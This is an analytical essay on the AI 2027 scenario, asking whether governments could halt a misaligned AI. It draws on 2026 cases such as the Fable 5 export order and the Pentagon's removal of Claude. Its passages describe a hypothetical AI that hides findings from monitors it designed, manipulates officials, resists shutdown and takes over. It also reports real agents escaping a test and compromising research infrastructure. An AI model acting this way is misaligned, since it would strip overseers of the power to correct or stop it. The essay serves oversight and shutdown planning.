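| Appeals court rules on a petition | 200 days (Anthropic's Washington case) | No | No | Yes |
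| Pentagon evaluates a new system thoroughly | Six months (assumed) | No | No | Yes |
| Congress passes a new law | Usually many months | No | Unlikely | Possible |
| Engineers develop the technology to monitor a treaty | One to two years (Plan A's estimate) | No | No | No |

On the scenario's dates, only the President and a judge willing to grant emergency relief could act before the end of December. With ten months, Congress and the rest of the courts could act too, but the November 2028 election would still come too late. These court times assume that somebody with a good case sues almost immediately after the vote.

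A slower takeoff would also make it easier for OpenBrain to stop. If Chinese research slowed by the same factor, DeepCent would be ten months behind instead of two. OpenBrain could then shut Agent-4 down for a long series of tests and still be ahead when they ended, which would remove the winning side's main argument in the October vote.

But ten months is probably an overestimate. Slower research would delay Agent-5, which arrives about a month after the vote. It would not obviously slow what happens over the following month, when officials get to know Agent-5 and start to rely on it, because that already happens at human speed. If only the wait for Agent-5 grew longer, institutions would have about six months in total, barely longer than Lin needed for a final ruling. By the same reasoning, a takeoff five times faster would leave them about five weeks.

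### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw a leading AI model, and it did so within a day. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations for defending computer systems.

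Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

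On Friday officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, a source there told Axios. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a license before exporting either model to any destination or releasing it to any foreign person "wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The stated concern was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or similar countries might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter did not order a shutdown,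 but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

The two sides disagreed about whether there was an emergency. According to Business Recorder, White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its faults, and that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. It added that applying this standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

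Commerce could move this fast because it could use an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license from now on. The department can send one without the public consultation that a new rule requires (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), and had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Other departments did not review the decision either, and Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

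The order's legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, while the order covered foreigners everywhere. It also questions whether answering someone's question over the internet counts as exporting the model. The order had still been in force for eleven days when a legal technology company sued on 23 June. The government withdrew it a week later.

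Congress was slower than the executive. Six days after the letter, legislators were still asking the department which laws it had relied on (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to foreigners who use American technology remotely, but it was not yet law when the dispute began.

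The government responded in one day partly because it had prepared during weeks of worry about this family of models. Bessent had been leading its response to Mythos for some time, and the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, according to press reports that Herrera and Nolan cite.

The models returned in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign employees, but reserved the right to change the terms (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Commerce spokesman Benno Kass praised the department's diligence over "just two weeks" in a statement quoted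 by Fortune (2026).

On 30 June Lutnick posted that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. During the shutdown, it trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

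This episode shows that Washington can act quickly. If a president wanted to stop Agent-5 in January 2028, the time needed to write an order would not be the obstacle. Agencies can also act without conclusive evidence, since Commerce acted on a disputed report from one company.

Lutnick's June order is much less useful as a model for stopping Agent-4 in October 2027, because it cut off outside users and Agent-4 has none. OpenBrain uses Agent-4 internally to do research and design a successor. The order affected Anthropic's own work only through its foreign employees, many of whom needed the models, and they were among the first to get Mythos 5 back. American employees could keep working throughout. Such an order would affect OpenBrain even less, because it will already have sidelined some of its non-American staff in May.

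The settlement has the same gap. Anthropic promised to let government testers examine its most capable new models before a broad release. A company that kept a model for its own research would not trigger the tests, and OpenBrain keeps Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 this way.

The order also ended after Anthropic fixed the fault that Amazon had reported. That may be a sensible reason to lift an order about a flawed safeguard, but it would be dangerous to do the same for a misaligned AI, because OpenBrain's quick fixes remove the warning signs without changing the AI's goals.

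Warning a company in advance could be dangerous too. Nine hours passed between the government's ultimatum and the shutdown. At 50 times human speed, that is nearly 19 days of thought for an AI that handles the company's cybersecurity and may be able to read its messages. When Chinese hackers steal Agent-2 in the scenario, the active part of the theft takes less than two hours. An order to shut down Agent-4 would have to take effect before Agent-4 learned about it.

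A better precedent for halting internal work came from a company, OpenAI. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026). Some other research continued.

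In August OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure environments after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the affected work used 59% less computing power on Astra, but researchers used about 85% of the freed computing power for other models. A company can evidently stop using one AI quickly without stopping its research. OpenBrain's safety team proposes roughly the same thing when it asks to suspend Agent-4 and return to Agent-3.

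### Newman's bottleneck objection and Greenblatt's reply

Whether institutions get two months or several years to act depends largely on how much AI can speed up AI research. Steve Newman, a software engineer who co-created the program that became Google Docs, called the scenario a bet against Amdahl's law. Under this rule from computing, the part of a job you cannot speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

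If 99% of research goes 1,000 times faster and the remaining 1% doesn't speed up at all, the overall gain is only about 91 times. AI 2027 estimates that people without AI help would need about a hundred years to reach full superintelligence, but its scenario gets there in about a year. The AI Futures Project's summary of Newman's argument puts the required speed-up at 250 times, which would be impossible if even 0.4% of the work stayed at the old pace.

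Newman expects at least one such bottleneck, partly because AIs do better on benchmarks than on real work. Whatever the bottleneck is, if 5% of a century's research stayed at human speed, that part alone would take five years, the slow end of the authors' range.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, answered with a thought experiment about pure mathematics, which he assumes for simplicity needs no computing power. He supposes there are a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster than normal, and expects that mathematics would advance more than 1,000 times faster. Mathematics also involves many different tasks, but the copies can do all of them, so no slow human task holds up the rest.

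Greenblatt argues that the same is true of AI research once an AI is better than the best human researchers at everything they do, which happens in August 2027 in the scenario. Before then, when AIs can program but still need people for other tasks, Newman's point has some merit, though Greenblatt doubts that it changes the overall result much.

The remaining possible limit is computing power, since AI researchers need chips to run experiments, however quickly they think. Greenblatt accepts that this could be very important, but thinks better judgment could get more than 100 times as much out of the same chips. The estimate starts from a guess that the best employee of an AI company uses computing power about ten times as well as the median one. An AI ahead of the best employee by twice that gap would use it 10 × 10, or 100, times as well as the best employee.

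Greenblatt's reply deals well with tasks that AIs supposedly cannot do. It is weaker on chips, because the factor of 100 extrapolates a trend among humans far beyond the human range, and nobody knows how much choosing experiments well can help. If chips were the only limit and better judgment made them 20 times as useful, a century of research would take five years.

AI 2027 includes a compute bottleneck. Its 300,000 copies of Agent-4, thinking at 50 times human speed, could work as many hours as 15 million people, and they are better researchers than any person, but they speed up algorithmic progress only about 50 times. In June 2027, when algorithmic progress is 10 times faster, overall progress is only about 5 times faster, because OpenBrain's supply of chips grows at the usual rate. The dispute is about whether the scenario allows enough for these limits.

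### How much AI speeds up research in late 2026

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In September 2026 it announced it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI labor for every workday of human labor, up from less than one before June.

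Research did not become four times faster as a result, and OpenAI warned that the overall pace would probably lag behind such measures. As agents take over more tasks, the ones hardest to automate take up more of the researchers' time and become the new bottlenecks, as Newman argues. Agents did very little high-level planning, and a person had to step in at least once on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

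OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), shows how quickly agents are improving. In October, agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). But success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI still considers people central to its research, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

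Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). His interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, but it suggests that DeepMind's October report may already be out of date.

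The most striking sign of acceleration is in data OpenAI released in November on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Under the usual scaling laws, the decline would have slowed. This counts against research having already hit a hard limit, but it concerns one company and one measure, and the falling loss alone does not show how much AI contributed to the improvement.

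METR separately estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, though the estimate's range is wide. At the start of 2027 in the scenario, the latest version of Agent-1 can double the pace of algorithmic progress and Agent-2 can triple it. By this rough comparison, reality seems to be near where the scenario is at that date. None of this evidence covers the stage that Newman and Greenblatt argue about, in which AIs do the whole job of the best researchers.

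The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved sharply, though its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened them only slightly. The November update brought the likely replacement of human AI researchers forward to 2027 and put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. The project therefore gives substantial weight to a takeoff about as fast as the one in *AI 2027*. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, and its forecast from there to superintelligence still relies on its model. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher working under human supervision is March 2028, seven months after OpenBrain reaches a similar stage in the story.

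Either date leaves Congress little time to give the government a faster way to halt internal use. In July 2026, within days of an OpenAI agent escaping a test and hacking a startup, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The bill will expire if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to start again in the year when the AI Futures Project expects takeoff to begin.

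## Whether governments could still withdraw a system they depend on

A kill switch is useful only if someone is willing to press it and the AI cannot run without whatever the switch cuts off. In the race ending, most senior officials come to depend on Agent-5 within a few months, which makes them reluctant to give it up. Agent-5 also depends on people to run power stations, make chips, repair machines and build factories, and replacing those people takes much longer. A shutdown remains possible while Agent-5 still needs them.

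### Why officials would resist losing Agent-5

AI 2027 compares losing Agent-5 to losing a laptop and a best friend. The laptop stands for the ability to work, since Agent-5 does any task like the best employee its user has ever had, but 100 times faster. The friend stands for the charismatic figure who appears on video calls and is better company than any human.

In AI 2027, this dependence spreads from the top down. At first only the most powerful officials can talk to Agent-5, while people below them use software and smaller AIs that it designed. By mid-2028 the public can use Agent-5 too, and its copies in government handle the loss of jobs so well that people are happy to be replaced. A president who switched it off then would at once lose a personal adviser, much of the government's software and the system managing an economic upheaval.

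No government has relied on an AI system like the one in AI 2027. The closest real case is the US military's removal of Claude in 2026, which tests whether an institution can give up an AI that its staff like and use in a war.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to pass the Pentagon's checks for classified networks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on those networks until shortly before the removal began. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the magazine that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It ran on top of other software and had no connection to weapons.

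Claude was still difficult to remove. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyzes intelligence and helps select targets, contained prompts and workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of Maven, according to a Reuters story in Air Force Times.

President Trump's order of 27 February gave the military six months to stop using Claude. In a post blacklisting Anthropic that day, Hegseth said the company would "continue to provide" its services to the Pentagon, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. The war with Iran began the next day, and American forces kept using Claude in it. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to other products,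 according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Many users did not want to switch. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building automated workflows with Claude. One federal agency's chief information officer also planned to delay, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Some staff who stopped using Claude went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. One official considered the order wasteful but said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

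Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, expected that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Most of the move took little more than six months. OpenAI signed a deal to put its models on classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. By 31 August, its ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

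On 10 September Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic, that Maven had switched months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). MeriTalk gave 29 September as the deadline for removing all Anthropic software, a month later than Trump's six-month period would suggest. The Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors an earlier deadline of 1 September (TechNews, 2026, *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早*).

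*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026) reported the ruling on 25 September. If the Pentagon kept to Michael's schedule, it finished within days of that ruling. The officials who had counted on a settlement have been wrong so far. Michael reaffirmed the ban in early September despite comments from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company. In October, 17 former officials asked the court to reconsider, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026).

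Michael led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, so his figures may overstate the progress. Even so, the removal suggests that an institution can give up an AI that its staff think is the best available, and that reluctant users delay this by months at most.

But the president and secretary who decided to remove Claude did not depend on it, and they were angry with its maker. The analysts, programmers and contractors who did depend on it wanted to keep it, but they answered to those two officials. In AI 2027, the heaviest users of Agent-5 are the officials who could order its removal. A president in 2028 could overrule reluctant analysts as easily as Trump did, but a president who relied on Agent-5 might not want to remove it.

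The government called Anthropic a threat to its supply chain, but then kept using Claude in combat during the six-month phase-out because it had no replacement ready. A similar phase-out of Agent-5, starting in January 2028, would last until July and give Agent-5 six months' notice.

A government in a hurry could skip the phase-out, because removing a model is much faster than replacing everything it did. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it is simple to take out one model and install another. Certifying new systems, rebuilding workflows and retraining people took months. If leaders believed that Agent-5 was about to kill everyone, they could disconnect the copies on their own networks the same day and make do with tools such as Excel.

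### Military reliance on AI in the Iran war

The Iran war showed how much the US military already relied on AI. Maven used a vast amount of classified data to suggest targets and rank them in real time, according to Washington Post sources cited by Capital Brief. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

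That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. This rate would be hard to sustain if every target needed a long human review, so commanders who had planned a campaign around it would struggle to return to slower methods. It does not prove that people approved targets without checking them, since many teams can work at once and planners may have chosen some targets well before the war.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

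Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026). Kahn's point that Claude could not fire a weapon is consistent with either account, because an AI that only recommends targets can still contribute to a mistake if people trust it too much.

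Changing models can temporarily worsen automation bias, the tendency to delegate too much to machines. Kahn, who studies this bias, worries about the first months after a switch. Operators who have learned where Claude goes wrong will look for the same errors in its replacement, which makes different ones.

The Pentagon has kept Maven but replaced Claude as the model inside it, and it has shown no sign of wanting to do without AI in targeting. In AI 2027, this reliance on AI in general, rather than on one model, is the dangerous kind, since nearly every AI that could replace Agent-5 is either untrustworthy or far less capable.

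### When no good substitute exists

Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying solely on one model, whoever made it. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from the ban because no part of its work depended on a single AI supplier (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Having several suppliers makes it easy to withdraw one model, provided the others do not have the same fault.

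After a backlash from its employees and the public, OpenAI amended its agreement with the Pentagon to add protections against surveillance, similar to those Anthropic had wanted and the Pentagon had objected to. The two companies shared a contract term, which both sides of the agreement could read and renegotiate. But if several companies' AIs shared a hidden goal, a government could replace one AI with another and wrongly believe it had solved the problem.

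A president who suspected Agent-5 could in principle go back to Agent-2, the scenario's one fairly trustworthy substitute. The AI Futures Project describes Agent-2 as "mostly aligned", with some tendency to flatter. Agent-3 is misaligned but does not plot against people, while Agent-4 does.

Going back to Agent-2 would cut the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by about 94%, because Agent-2 triples that pace while Agent-4 multiplies it by about 50. This doesn't count Agent-5's advantages. Large groups of Agent-2 copies also do not work together very effectively. China stole Agent-2 in February 2027 and has since built better models, so an American government using Agent-2 would expect its enemy to have better advice and better weapons.

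Real officials put up with large losses of productivity when far less is at stake. One told Vincent in September that a personal Claude subscription at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let this official build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. The Pentagon accepts such losses every day, so a large drop in productivity would not by itself make withdrawal impossible. But the official had not had a faster tool taken away at work, and nobody feared that the delay would make America lose a war.

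A president would therefore find Agent-5 easiest to withdraw if China gave up its own AI at the same time, because both countries would return to weaker systems without either gaining an advantage. This is why a verified agreement matters even though the United States could physically withdraw Agent-5 alone.

### Automation and the loss of human refusal

A government also depends on people who might disobey it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that this is an important check on power and that advanced AI could remove it. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going. An illegal order fails if enough of them refuse it, but AI systems that do all these jobs need not refuse.

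Forethought mainly worries about people using AI to seize power, such as a president, a general or a chief executive. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A leader with enough autonomous weapons would not need to persuade any soldiers to join a coup. Strikes and civil disobedience would also be much less effective, because AIs could do the strikers' work.

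This could happen without a fully automated army. Coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Armed forces will be cautious about autonomous weapons, but Forethought expects competition with other countries to make them hurry, as it does in AI 2027.

The argument also applies to Agent-5 in the race ending, except that nobody needs to plan a coup because the AI itself is the disloyal party. Automation first removes people who might refuse the AI's recommendations, such as an officer who will not connect it to a weapon. It then removes the people who could carry out a shutdown. If robots guard the datacenters and AIs run the power grid, a president who orders the electricity cut has to rely on the AI system to shut itself down.

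To prevent coups, Forethought wants military AIs to follow the law and sometimes refuse orders, even when a commander insists that the orders are legal. A misaligned AI with the same discretion could refuse a shutdown by claiming that the President had no legal authority to order it. So a government would need to write the shutdown power into law beforehand and keep people in control of the shutdown switches.

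OpenBrain's employees lose their leverage over the company early in the scenario. In May 2027, when it sidelines or fires those who sympathize with AI safety, losing them is only "somewhat costly" because AIs already do so much of the work. In June, its research would still slow by half without humans. By September, its staff can barely follow what Agent-4 is doing, so a strike by its researchers would hardly slow the work.

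Still, people whose labor is no longer essential can have political influence. In October OpenBrain's employees protest against a plan to replace their chief executive, and the White House gives way. Real employees also helped push OpenAI to change its Pentagon contract in 2026, when the company needed them. As Forethought argues, strikes would become weaker as AIs take over the work, but that doesn't mean public protest would stop mattering. The larger obstacle in 2028 is that Agent-5 seems to be doing well, so the remaining employees have little to protest about.

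The Pentagon's removal of Claude shows why human refusal shouldn't be overrated. Many staff thought the removal was foolish, and a few delayed it, but most obeyed to protect their careers. People like them might also help install Agent-5 despite their doubts.

### Friction before and after adoption

Anthropic spent 18 months getting clearance for classified projects, and the Pentagon needed about half a year to move most of its classified work off Claude. Slow procedures and settled habits contributed to both delays. They delay the adoption of a dangerous AI if officials become suspicious beforehand, but they also delay its removal if officials become suspicious afterwards.

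In the race ending, Agent-5 enters government in about a month, almost without resistance, because OpenBrain and the White House want it there. If removing it met as much resistance as removing Claude did, removal would take about five months longer than adoption, which would favor the AI. A six-month evaluation at the start would roughly cancel out this advantage and give people less time to build their work around the system.

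Kahn calls software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and says that even installing Microsoft Office takes many months. This slowness would protect humanity only if it delayed Agent-5's arrival but not its removal, and political leaders can waive the rules that would delay its arrival. The better safeguard is to keep older systems running and have staff practice with them, as hospitals practice working without their computers. Agencies could then disconnect a suspect model at once and still do their jobs.

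### What Agent-5 still needs from people in 2028

At the end of 2027, Agent-5 has superhuman intelligence but almost no physical body. It runs in datacenters that people built, on chips that mostly come from Taiwan, with electricity from a grid that people maintain. The scenario puts OpenBrain's peak demand in 2026 at 6 gigawatts, about as much as six large nuclear reactors produce, and all AI in the US at 33 gigawatts, or 2.5% of the country's generating capacity. Nobody can hide machines that use this much power, and utilities know where their lines go. China's datacenters are even more concentrated, with more than half of DeepCent's computing power next to a single nuclear plant in August 2027.

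The special economic zones begin to change this in 2028, though people do much of the early work there. Agent-5 uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to direct them in every detail of building its factories. If they walked out, construction would slow sharply.

By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month. AI 2027 does not give the total built by then. It would be about 3 million if output rose steadily from zero at the start of July, or 6 million if it rose steadily from zero at the start of January. If each robot did as much per hour as a person and worked 120 hours a week, the robots would supply as much labor as 9 to 18 million people on 40-hour weeks. American manufacturing employs roughly 12 to 13 million people.

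If monthly output then doubled during 2029, the zones would add about 17 million robots that year. The total would reach 20 to 23 million, which could do the work of 60 to 70 million people. The scenario allows for even faster growth, because a doubling time of about a year is for a fully autonomous robot economy, and trade with people shortens it.

So Agent-5 might have enough robots to maintain its own datacenters by the end of 2028, but the robots also need steel, copper, fuel, spare parts and new chips. The AI Futures Project expects the robot economy to become responsible for its own raw materials and energy only when it is about as large as the human economy.

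That point could be years away. If the robot economy were a tenth the size of the human economy at the end of 2028, it would need 3.3 doublings to catch up, which would take until spring 2032 at one doubling a year. AI 2027 has economic growth speed up about 32-fold over a few years, which would cut a 20-year doubling time to just under eight months. At that rate, the two economies would be equal in early 2031, several months after the AI kills everyone in the story. The one-tenth figure is only an illustration, but to catch up by mid-2030 at the same rate, the robot economy would have to start at about a fifth of the human economy's size.

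An AI that planned to do without people would not need to match their whole economy. It would not have to produce food, clothes or housing for eight billion humans, and it would inherit their mines, power stations and stockpiles. The chip supply chain is probably the hardest part to replace, because it uses specialized machines and materials from many countries. But the AI's existing chips would keep working for some years, so it could finish building a chip industry after the people were gone.

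On these assumptions, Agent-5 might be barely able to survive without human cooperation by early 2029, and could do so comfortably by the end of that year. This is consistent with the scenario, in which only a few niche human industries still sell anything useful to the robot economy by late 2029.

### When a shutdown would stop working

Governments could lose the physical ability to withdraw an AI while it still depends on people. An AI with enough weapons could force people to keep its power on, or pay some of them to do it while it defended the datacenters against others. In early 2028, Agent-5 promises the military new weapons within a few months, so it could have a large influence over American forces before it has enough robots to replace American workers.

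The table gives rough estimates for an order to cut the power to Agent-5's datacenters or, if that failed, to destroy them. The estimates assume a determined President who uses people and communications that do not depend on Agent-5.

| Time in the race ending | What Agent-5 needs from people | Would a physical shutdown work? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Nearly all power, chips, repairs and construction | Probably |
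| Mid-2028 | Nearly the same, plus labor for the new factories | Probably, but it is harder to find every copy after the public release |
| End of 2028 | Raw materials, energy, most chips and some labor | About even odds, depending on who controls the new weapons |
| Mid-2029 | Some materials and chips | Probably not |
| End of 2029 | A few niche goods | No |

By this estimate, governments would lose the physical ability to withdraw Agent-5 around the end of 2028, give or take six months. That is about a year after the month that AI 2027 calls humanity's last plausible chance. People would have lost the will to stop Agent-5 well before they became physically unable to.

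The physical point might move to late 2029 if factories took a year longer to reach a million robots a month. It could come earlier if the military handed over its command networks quickly, or if Agent-5 hid working copies around the world after its public release. Copies without large datacenters would be slower and less dangerous, but they could start again later.

Agent-5's caution protects people less than it seems to. While people trust it, Agent-5 loses little by waiting until it is nearly certain to win, but an imminent shutdown would change that. An AI facing certain deletion might fight even if it had only a 50% chance of winning. People would therefore do better to act in early 2028, when the AI would probably lose, than to give it an ultimatum at the end of the year.

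### Emergency powers and shutdown plans

An American president could try to shut down datacenters under Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. The section lets the President close any facility for wire communication and remove its equipment after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. The arms race of 2028 might well count as a threat of war, but a company would argue that the section doesn't cover datacenters because Congress wrote it for telegraph and telephone networks.

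Other powers are less suited to withdrawing a system. The Defense Production Act works better for making companies supply something than for making them stop. Export controls took Fable 5 offline within a day in June 2026 but left Anthropic's American staff free to use it. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, but this power covers models on the European market and would not reach one that an American company used only internally.

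In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The federal AI Kill Switch Act is still only a bill.

Texas has something closer to a physical switch. To prevent blackouts, a 2025 law requires new electricity users of 75 megawatts or more, including large datacenters, to have equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them when power runs short. But datacenters usually have backup generators with fuel for a day or more, so an AI shutdown would also need someone on site to turn those off.

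The US government does not appear to have published a plan for shutting down AI datacenters in an emergency. AI 2027 does not explain who controls its August 2027 shutdown system or whether anyone tests it. A useful shutdown system would need a current list of sites, people at each one who could cut both grid and backup power by hand, and a way to reach them without OpenBrain's software. The government would have to set this up before Agent-4 took over the company's cybersecurity, and rehearse it often enough that cutting the power seemed like a routine precaution.

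## Whether decision-makers would see a reason to stop

Even a well-rehearsed shutdown needs someone to order it. In the race ending, nobody with the authority to do so in 2028 believes that anything is wrong with Agent-5. Agent-5 influences what officials think, and nobody has clear evidence against it. Critics expect people to be harder to manipulate, and an AI's plotting to be harder to hide, than the story assumes.

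### How much persuasion the story needs

In AI 2027, Agent-5 uses ordinary office politics and lobbying. Its advice is better than any human lobbyist's, and it reacts faster to events. Many officials already believe that it is safe, so it only has to support that belief with arguments and evidence faster than critics can answer them. The AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligence might be able to type a few lines that would make any reader betray their country, but it left this out of the story because it isn't sure this would work on a typical person.

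The authors' claim that a typical lobbyist's political skills would be enough is easiest to check step by step.

| Step in the race ending | What it takes | Could a typical lobbyist do it? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027: the Oversight Committee grants more autonomy | Impressive prototypes, and control over which findings reach the committee | The pitch, yes; the control, no |
| November 2027: the President rejects China's offer | OpenBrain's leaders point out that America is winning | Yes, and people do it |
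| December 2027: senior officials come to rely on Agent-5 | Better advice than any human can give | No, but this takes expertise more than charm |
| 2028: generals take people out of military decisions | Warnings about China and a promise of new weapons | Yes |
| Mid-2028: many suspicious people relax | Long talks with an AI they find lovable and wise | Probably not, but these people have little power |
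| 2029: both countries adopt Consensus-1 | A peace plan whose technical core people can't check | The pitch, yes; the design, no |
| 2030: the robot economy expands into areas where people live | Captured governments and media | No, but the AI could use force by then |

Most of what decision-makers hear could come from Agent-5, acting as a lobbyist. In the late 1950s, Air Force officers and politicians convinced many Americans that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, spy satellite photographs had helped to show that the "missile gap" actually favored the United States. Agent-5's warnings about Chinese weapons could mislead people in the same way, but Agent-5 would probably also be analyzing the photographs that could correct them.

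Agent-5 can keep worrying findings from the committee because it designed much of the system that monitors it. No human lobbyist has that kind of control over evidence, because lobbyists face opposing lobbyists, reporters and investigators who have their own documents. AI 2027 is therefore right that Agent-5 doesn't need unusual charm, but Agent-5 does need to be far better than people at hiding things and giving useful advice. Proof that somebody would find the hidden evidence would weaken the scenario more than proof that people resist manipulation.

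### Silver's objection and Konnikova's reply

The election forecaster Nate Silver and the psychologist Maria Konnikova, who both play poker, disagreed about how easily AI could manipulate people in *Will AI Radically Change the World by 2027?* (2025), an episode of their podcast *Risky Business*. Silver, who had given feedback on a draft of AI 2027, thinks people are stubborn and judge a new claim by what they already know and who is making it. He also expects them to know that they are talking to an AI that is trying to persuade them. A poker player can ignore an opponent's chatter, or even choose some moves at random so that it has no effect. Silver distrusts politicians who seem too smooth, such as Gavin Newsom, for much the same reason.

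Konnikova replied that poker is a poor comparison because everyone at the table expects deception. The best con artists are charming and don't seem to be selling anything. An AI could influence someone who had only asked it to summarize a report, because the order and framing of information affect what readers conclude. Konnikova has also seen intelligent people fall for a con and then insist that nobody had fooled them.

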